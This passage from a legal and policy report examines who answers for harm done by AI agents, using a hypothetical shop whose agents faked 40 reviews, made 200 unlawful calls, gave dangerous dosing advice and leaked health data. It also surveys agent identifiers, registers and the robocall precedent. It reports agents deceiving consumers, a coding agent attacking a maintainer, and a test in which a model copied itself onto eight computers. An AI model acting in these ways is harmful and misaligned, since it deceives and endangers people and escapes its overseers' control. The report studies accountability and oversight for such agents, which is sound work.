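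*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found in March that skills ran with the operator's authority and that the software did not check their signatures on download, so a bad skill could do a lot of damage. If Dana's marketing agent had learned from a skill to invent reviews, the skill's author would be the obvious defendant, but that author may be known only by an anonymous account.

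Section 230 would probably protect the registry in the United States, because somebody else wrote the skill. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court applied it to most of the claims over a fake cryptocurrency wallet in Apple's App Store, but not to claims about Apple's own statements on the store's safety. In the EU, a host is normally protected until it knows that something it stores is illegal.

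A registry that scans a skill, flags it and leaves it up has therefore given a claimant evidence that it knew of a possible problem. Because the scanners are so unreliable, a single flag is weak evidence, but a flag followed by users' complaints would be much stronger. Liability is harder to settle when agents pick their own skills. Srinivasan notes that American law on component parts assumes a manufacturer chose the parts beforehand, whereas an agent may choose them while working.

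### The European exemption and open-source stewards

The EU's new product liability directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its recitals, posting code on an open repository doesn't normally count as commercial, and neither does supply by a non-profit. The exemption doesn't apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data in exchange and uses them for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

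The exemption depends on how someone supplies the code, so the same code can be exempt when a foundation publishes it and covered when a company sells it as a service. It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a firm gives its framework away but makes its money from support contracts, because the directive sets no threshold for how much paid business makes the free download commercial. OpenAI's hiring of Steinberger does not by itself make the foundation's software commercial.

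A business that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for the software's defects. Under the recitals, the victim can pursue this business but not the volunteers, who never put a product on the market. If a fault in the free framework had cut the label out of the text sent to the model, Dana's company, as the probable manufacturer of the support agent, would owe the European customer compensation for a bug it did not write. It would have nobody to recover the money from.

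The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 regulates some open-source organisations, but more lightly than manufacturers. It applies to an *open-source software steward*, a legal person such as a foundation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. An individual who publishes code as a hobby is not a steward. A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but authorities cannot fine it. These duties apply from December 11, 2027. The OpenClaw Foundation appears to be a steward, though no authority has confirmed this.

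Companies that sell installable software have heavier duties than stewards, including shipping it with secure default settings. If a company breaches these duties, an injured customer could also benefit from the product liability directive's presumption of a defect. The steward rules give victims neither that presumption nor compensation. They also would not have prevented the triple-dose advice, which was not a security failure.

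### The Tornado Cash prosecution

Courts have not yet decided whether the developer of an agent framework is liable for what its users do. The closest test is the criminal case against Roman Storm, who co-founded Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' cryptocurrency so outsiders cannot trace who paid whom. Prosecutors charged him with separate conspiracies to launder money, run an unlicensed money transmitting business, and violate sanctions. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024), they alleged that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered more than $1 billion through the service.

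Storm argued that the government was prosecuting him for writing code. Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in September 2024, saying she could not accept as a matter of law that he was on trial "merely for writing code" (Blockhead, 2024). She also held that the "functional capability" of code is not speech under the First Amendment. A year earlier, in *Risley v. Uniswap*, the same judge had dismissed a civil suit against the developers of a cryptocurrency exchange over scam tokens that strangers traded on it. She compared the claim to suing the maker of a self-driving car because someone used it to rob a bank.

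On August 6, 2025, a jury convicted Storm on the money-transmitting count, which carries up to five years in prison, and could not agree on the other two. Prosecutors want to retry him on both, and he has asked the judge to acquit him. As of August 2026, the judge had not ruled on his request and had set the retrial for April 26, 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). His lawyers have pointed her to *Cox*.

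Prosecutors relied on much more than code to convict Storm. The evidence showed that he and his partners paid for the infrastructure, promoted the service and took out more than $12 million in profits, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. He also kept going after the FBI had publicly linked one large theft to North Korean hackers. The DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, therefore overstates the danger in telling the judge that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer whose code is later misused" (Crypto Valley Journal, 2026).

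The comparison with a framework developer is therefore loose. Storm's crime concerned moving money, which has its own federal rules, and no similar law covers agent software. Prosecutors also had to prove what he knew beyond reasonable doubt, while an injured customer suing in negligence only has to show that carelessness was more likely than not. The volunteers behind Dana's framework earn nothing from her agents, run none of the computers involved and know nothing about the reviews. A platform that hosts agents for a fee and does nothing about repeated complaints of fake reviews is much closer to Storm's position.

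### Dana with a free framework and with a hosted one

If Dana had built her agents on OpenClaw, the customer in hospital would have a weak claim against its developers, because the framework only passed a question to the model and returned the answer. It would be hard to call the missing limit on medical questions a defect in software that people also use to sort their email. The people who received the calls would have an even weaker claim, since the developers neither placed the calls nor knew about them. California's AB 316 would stop the developers from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but they wouldn't need that argument. In the EU, the exemption would probably protect them, and Dana's company would be liable for the developers' mistakes as well as its own.

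Suppose instead that she had paid $50 a month for a hosted platform that sells ready-made sales and support agents to online shops. The platform designed the support agent to talk to the public for sellers like her, so it should have expected questions about doses, and it could easily have limited the agent to quoting the label. American claimants would still have to argue that the agent is a product or prove negligence, but the platform is a much better target than the volunteers. In the EU the exemption would not apply, and if the support agent was defective, the customer could collect her full €150,000 from the platform.

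If the platform dialled the numbers through its own phone system and chose whom to call, recipients could also argue that the platform made the calls itself, and could seek the $100,000 minimum from a company able to pay it.

If Dana's contract with the host caps liability at a year's fees, she could recover at most $600. She would benefit mainly from having a solvent company as a co-defendant, since anything the host pays the customer reduces what the customer can collect from her. Regulators could still fine her company for the reviews and the emails.

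## Identifying and registering agents so that the operator can be found

Anyone who received one of Dana's 200 calls has a claim under the TCPA, but first has to find out whom to sue. The recipient heard a synthetic voice and saw a phone number, which the company may have rented for a week. The customer in hospital can identify the business more easily, because she got her advice on the shop's own website.

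People harmed by an agent have not always been able to find out who runs it. The operator of the coding agent that attacked software maintainer Scott Shambaugh eventually explained the set-up but stayed anonymous. Naming the wrong company can also be expensive for that company. MEDvidi has had to defend a lawsuit over texts that may have come from MEDVi's marketing.

Even a company's name may not be enough to identify its owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that many states, including Delaware and Wyoming, let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. A federal register of owners has exempted American companies since March 2025. A claimant can still deliver court papers to the company's official address and ask a judge to order disclosure of the owner's name.

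The INFORM Consumers Act, which took effect in June 2023, requires American online marketplaces to verify the identity of anyone who makes at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar rule. Neither rule covers a shop like Dana's, which sells from its own website.

### Five measures

Lawmakers and engineers have proposed several ways to close this gap, and people often treat them as one.

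| Measure | What it shows | Who learns it | Familiar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | The other party is software | The person dealing with it | A "recorded message" notice |
| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, with a link to whoever answers for it | The website, phone company or shop that the agent contacts | A number plate |
| Authenticated delegation | A particular person allowed this agent to do this | The business the agent deals with | A signed letter of authority |
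| Customer check | Who opened the account | The model provider or platform | A bank asking for a passport |
| Agent registration | Who answers for the agent | A regulator, or anyone who looks it up | The vehicle register |

Each can exist without the others. A chatbot can say that it is an AI without revealing who runs it. An agent's identifier doesn't help anyone find the operator if nobody recorded who the operator is. A provider may know who Dana is without telling anyone.

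### Laws on telling people they face an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act probably requires Dana's company to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It has applied since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Small businesses face the lower of the two, so a shop with €500,000 in sales could pay at most €15,000.

Article 50 also requires companies whose systems generate text to mark that text, as far as technically feasible, so that software can recognise it as artificial. A review site that looked for such marks might have caught the 40 reviews. But a short review has little room for a hidden mark, and rewording can remove it.

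None of this identifies the operator. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) observe in *IDs for AI Systems* that people who know they are dealing with an AI may still not know which one it is, or whom to pursue if it harms them.

The United States has no general federal rule, and state laws differ. Since 2019 California has banned using a bot to sell things online with intent to mislead people about whether it is human. Dana had no such intent, so that law probably doesn't apply to her. Regardless of intent, a 2025 Maine law bans using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless the business clearly says otherwise. In Utah, most businesses have to disclose their use of generative AI only when a customer asks.

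An older FCC rule does more to identify the operator, because it requires a call in an artificial voice to begin with the name of the business responsible for it. Dana's sales agent therefore had to give the shop's name, which would tell the people it called whom to sue. Any call that left out the name also broke this rule.

### How an agent identifier would work

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) described an identifier that links an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea further by attaching the identifier to an *instance*, meaning one running copy of a system with one user and one history, such as a single chat session. Two copies of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions.

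Suppose Dana's sales agent had an identifier. A call could then lead back to her as follows:

1. Someone issues the identifier when the agent starts. A platform that runs agents for its customers could do this automatically. Dana runs her own agents, so she would request one from an outside service, much as website owners get free security certificates from Let's Encrypt.
2. The identifier combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. It links to a description of the system, a record of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that this one created or that created it.
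3. The issuer signs the identifier with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
4. When the agent asks to place a call, the phone company checks the signature and confirms that the identifier belongs to this agent. It stores the identifier with its record of the call.
5. The person called complains to the phone company, which passes the identifier to the police or a regulator. They ask the issuer who requested it, with a warrant if necessary.

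A review site or a payment service could make the same check before accepting a post or an order. Neither would need to see Dana's name. Chan and colleagues would add the user's identity only where the stakes are high, and suggest that perhaps only the authorities should be able to read it.

The check in the fourth step has to catch identifiers that an attacker has altered in transit, forged, or taken from someone else and attached to his own agent. Misuse of a genuine identifier could put its innocent owner under suspicion, so Chan and colleagues warn against treating an identifier as conclusive evidence.

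One paper gives the example of a fraudster whose agent creates sub-agents through several AI companies and has each one make scam calls. The police could follow links between the agents' identifiers from a sub-agent to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that the police could try tracing internet addresses instead, so identifiers might only save time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) casts more doubt on this method because internet addresses can change and several people may share one.

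This scheme is hard to apply to Dana's set-up. Her model provider receives a stream of requests and may not be able to tell that five agents are sending them, in which case it couldn't issue an identifier for each. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a user who builds her own system from a company's models can go unnoticed in this way.

### Proof that someone gave the agent authority

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not whether anyone allowed the action. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The technology need not be very new, since calendar services already check that a user has granted a digital permission before they let an app read the user's appointments.

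Payment companies have gone furthest with this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three systems for agents that shop:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's approval as a signed mandate, which is tied to the exact contents of the purchase, and returns a receipt.
- OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol standardises how an agent checks out.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify the agent that is visiting it.

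Tying the approval to the contents stops anyone from using a mandate for one pair of shoes to buy ten. A fraudster might still present the same mandate twice, so other researchers have proposed making each one work only once. *Provable Authority*'s own protocol also checks an agent's spending against a running total, so an agent with a monthly limit of $1,000 couldn't exceed it by placing ten $200 orders at once.

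These systems mainly protect shops from other people's buying agents. They would have helped in Sebastian Heyneman's case, because the seller could have checked whether he had approved the Davos sponsorship. Dana's agents sell, so a mandate would be useful evidence against her company only if her marketing agent bought the reviews from someone else. The payment would then show whose authority the agent used.

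The US standards institute, NIST, is working on agent identity more generally but has not yet produced a standard. NIST (2026) released a concept paper on February 5 and took comments until April 2. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, covers basic questions, including what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last for one task or permanently, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, and the centre plans a demonstration project.

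NIST has also published blog posts on the subject, including *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) in August and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. The concept paper is about how a large organisation can identify agents in its own systems. That helps a bank keep track of its software, but a stranger who gets a call from a one-person shop's agent needs the agent to have an identity that works between companies.

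Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies also have no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to tell whether any of these schemes would work at scale.

### Customer checks by model providers

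Dana's provider already has some information about her, even if only a card number and an email address. Some providers ask for more. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government document before using some of its most advanced models. China requires companies that offer tools for generating text, images or voices to check their users' real identities, for instance through a mobile number. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, a rule that would not have covered Dana.

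A customer check reveals the customer's name only when somebody requests it. A person who received a call would have to work out which of several model companies had supplied the words, then get a court order. The FTC could demand the records directly, but it would also need to know which company to ask. An identifier that named the provider would solve that problem, so the two measures work much better together.

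Providers may also have a legal reason to keep their checks shallow. A supplier is more exposed to liability under Section 5 if it had reason to know that a customer was breaking the law, and a provider that asks detailed questions about each customer's business will learn more. Lawmakers could address this by making the checks compulsory and stating that a check alone does not prove knowledge.

### Registers that already exist

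No general law in the United States, the EU or the UK requires a business like Dana's to register its agents, though some narrower registers come close.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to register themselves and the system in a public database before they sell it or put it into use. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that this probably leaves out most agents, and that nothing links what a system later does to its entry. Running a supplement shop is not a high-risk use, so Dana does not have to register anything.

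China has the broadest system. Since 2022 it has required online services that could influence public opinion to file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator, and in 2023 it extended the requirement to generative AI. A company that builds a public service on someone else's approved model must register with the regulator's local office and display the model's name and filing number. Since September 2025, companies must also put hidden labels in AI-generated files that identify the service provider. Chinese investigators can therefore often trace a file to the service that made it, but they would need that service's user records to find someone like Dana.

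Some American states require businesses that use certain sales methods to register. In Texas, a business needs a permit from the Public Utility Commission to use equipment that dials stored numbers and plays a prerecorded or synthesised sales message with no live operator. The law long predates AI agents, but Dana's sales agent seems to fit the description, so she probably needed a permit if it called anyone in Texas.

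### Proposals to register agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that governments register agents and give them verifiable identities, much as they register companies. She treats registration as legal infrastructure that lawmakers can build before they agree on what agents may do. Hadfield also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which distinguishes linking an agent to a person from making that person's name public.

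*How to Count AIs* goes further and proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued, and a national register would list its number, owners and public keys. The owners would give the master key to a managing agent, which could issue limited keys to other agents, such as one that allows purchases up to $100. A bank or shop would check each key against the register in a fraction of a second.

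Anything an agent did with one of these keys would count as the A-corp's own act. The company could not argue that an agent had acted for its own purposes, because the law would not treat the agent as separate from the company. Dana already owns a company, so the change would be small for her, but the person who received a call could find that company at once.

The injured customer would gain less, because Arbel and colleagues' proposal would normally keep limited liability. To collect more than the A-corp owns, she would still have to show that Dana was personally at fault.

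The paper also suggests that fines could influence the AI itself. An agent needs money and computing power to reach its goal, so one that runs an A-corp should avoid conduct that puts the company's assets at risk. This seems optimistic in Dana's case. Her agents had a quarterly sales target, while a fine or a judgment might arrive a year later. The owner can also withdraw the profits before then, and the paper acknowledges that this would limit the incentive.

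Kevin Werbach proposes three levels of registration in *Agents, Inc.* (2026). As Blycha and colleagues describe them, the basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The next records what the agent does, who is responsible for it and what data it can use, and gives the operator legal protections in return. At the top level, the operator also agrees to a procedure for resolving disputes and posts a bond, which is the only one of these measures that would help when an owner can't pay.

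*Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, describes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Under AULA, the operator registers an agent when creating it and attaches machine-readable contracts that set out what the agent may do. Software checks every significant act against these contracts before the agent takes it. If an act is outside the agent's authority, the software blocks it or refers it to a human. Werbach's scheme, by contrast, mostly deals with breaches after they happen.

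Dana wrote no limits for her agents, so AULA would have had little to check the fake reviews against except the law. According to the paper, AULA contracts can also apply relevant legislation, but software would then have to decide whether a review was fake, which it can't do reliably without the customer list. No experiment has yet shown how well AULA works, and Blycha and colleagues list testing among their open questions.

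The proposals also differ on how to make people register. *How to Count AIs* argues that a voluntary register would fail, partly because an agent can harm people who never chose to deal with it. The people on Dana's calling list, for example, had no chance to check her agent before it called them. Some businesses would also rather not know whom they are serving. The paper therefore proposes requiring operators to register and other businesses to check that they have. A business that skipped the check would share liability for the harm.

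Blycha and colleagues want registration to become a condition of doing business, as it is for companies, cars and ships. They add that a firm could start now by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, just as a bank refuses unidentified customers. Each firm that did so would put pressure on the businesses it deals with to register their agents.

### What happened with robocalls

The United States has already tried much of this with phone calls. A 2019 law told the FCC to make phone companies authenticate caller ID, and most large ones had to start by June 30, 2021. The company where a call begins adds a digital signature with one of three grades. The top grade means the company knows the customer and the customer is allowed to use the number shown. The bottom grade means only that the call entered the company's network.

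The FCC also set up a Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies must describe how they prevent illegal calls. Since September 2021, phone companies have had to refuse calls that come directly from a company not in the database. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database, which cut them off from the rest of the network.

The results are mixed. YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received about 58 billion robocalls in 2019 and 53 billion in 2024, though both figures include lawful calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell more sharply, from about 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year to about 2 million in 2024. Call blocking and lawsuits also contributed to these declines, and some people may have stopped complaining. Many calls still arrive unsigned because older phone lines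 cannot carry the signature.

Identification worked best when the FCC used it to cut off a particular caller. One group made more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021, mostly about car warranties. In July 2022 the FCC told phone companies to stop carrying its traffic, and later reported that such calls had fallen by 99 per cent.

A signature is only as reliable as the check behind it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom gave the calls the top grade without properly checking that the customer had the right to use the number, which belonged to someone else. Investigators still traced the calls within about two weeks, with help from phone companies' records. Lingo paid $1 million, and the FCC fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

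Regulators can identify a robocaller and still fail to collect the fine. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790.

Identification is harder to enforce for agents than for phone calls. A few thousand phone companies carry every call, and the FCC can order any of them to refuse traffic. But an agent can post a review through an ordinary web browser and may be mistaken for a person.

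### Evasion, privacy, cost and control

Anyone can download an open model, run it at home and give it no identifier. Chan and colleagues would have services such as phone companies and banks require one, because an agent needs these services no matter who runs it. A site could also limit how much an unidentified visitor can do, which would hardly bother a person but would slow an agent posting hundreds of messages.

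Blycha and colleagues apply the same idea to models that copy themselves. In a simplified test by Anthropic's researchers, an openly available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials. Registration wouldn't stop a copy from taking over a computer, but if most businesses checked the register, they would refuse to trade with a copy that had no entry. A determined fraudster could still lend or steal an identifier, or register a company in a friend's name. Registration is more useful against careless owners like Dana than against professional criminals.

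Recording everything an agent does can harm people's privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, warns that less anonymity can endanger people and discourage whistleblowers. It adds that hackers could steal a database linking identifiers to users, governments could demand it, and companies could use identifiers to track users across sites, as they do with cookies.

One reply is to separate the identifier from the name. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, where the shop learns that the card is valid and only the bank knows the customer, unless a legal order requires disclosure. They also propose that A-corps disclose their owners and record changes publicly, but they don't fully reconcile the two ideas. AULA's register would leave names out, and a trusted intermediary could hold them, as internet providers now do for their subscribers. These designs protect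 Dana from curious shops and advertisers but do little against a government that can order the intermediary to open its files.

The cost to tiny firms depends on what registration involves. The FCC charges phone companies $100 to file in its robocall database, which Dana could easily afford. Writing machine-readable contracts for five agents would cost her much more, unless a platform supplied standard ones. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for acts with serious consequences, such as large payments and contacting people. A hobbyist whose agent sorts his own email would then have no registration costs.

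A register that leads to an agent's operator has to check identity documents or company records, and those checks cost money. Let's Encrypt is a popular model because its certificates are free and automatic, but it avoids the cost of identity checks by verifying only that someone controls a web address. Fraudulent websites can get its certificates too.

Large companies could also use the rules to control the market. If the main payment credentials come from Google, OpenAI and Visa, a shop that builds agents on free software may need their approval to trade. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) prefers identifiers that anyone can generate without a central provider. This removes the need for approval, but an identifier that someone generates themselves doesn't show who owns it, so someone else still has to vouch for the link to a person.

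AULA's register would be independent of AI companies and accredited by government. Nooriam, which developed AULA's protocols, currently maintains them, and the paper suggests that an independent standards body could take over. Certifiers need supervision as well. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites but often did none of the checks it claimed, and a 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one. A register that takes fees from operators and rarely checks them could become just as unreliable.

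### Which of Dana's violations would have come to light

Most of these measures help after somebody has noticed a wrong. Only an identifier would have done much to expose one.

| Measure | What it would have done in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Exposed nothing, but might have made the customer doubt the advice about a triple dose |
| Agent identifier | Shown the review site that 40 "customers" were one agent, and linked the 200 calls to one source |
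| Authenticated delegation | Shown that her company had let the agents post and call, and blocked the transfer of health answers if she had forbidden it |
| Customer check | Given a regulator her name once it knew which provider to ask |
| Agent registration | Put her company's name behind the identifier on the reviews and calls |

Identifiers would help with the reviews only if the site required them from agents and could spot agents that hid. Otherwise, the marketing agent could open 40 accounts and post as 40 people. The people who were called already knew they hadn't agreed to it, so they needed only the operator's name.

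Identification adds little in the cases of the emails and the triple dose, because both came openly from the shop and the people affected could see what was wrong or soon found out.

The 3,000 customers whose health answers went to the advertising platform would still not know about it, because no measure in the table requires anyone to tell them. An identifier on the agent would have given the platform no new information, since it already knew whose account had sent the data. Under European law, the 72 hours for reporting a data breach start only when the company becomes aware of it, which at Dana's company means when Dana reads the logs.
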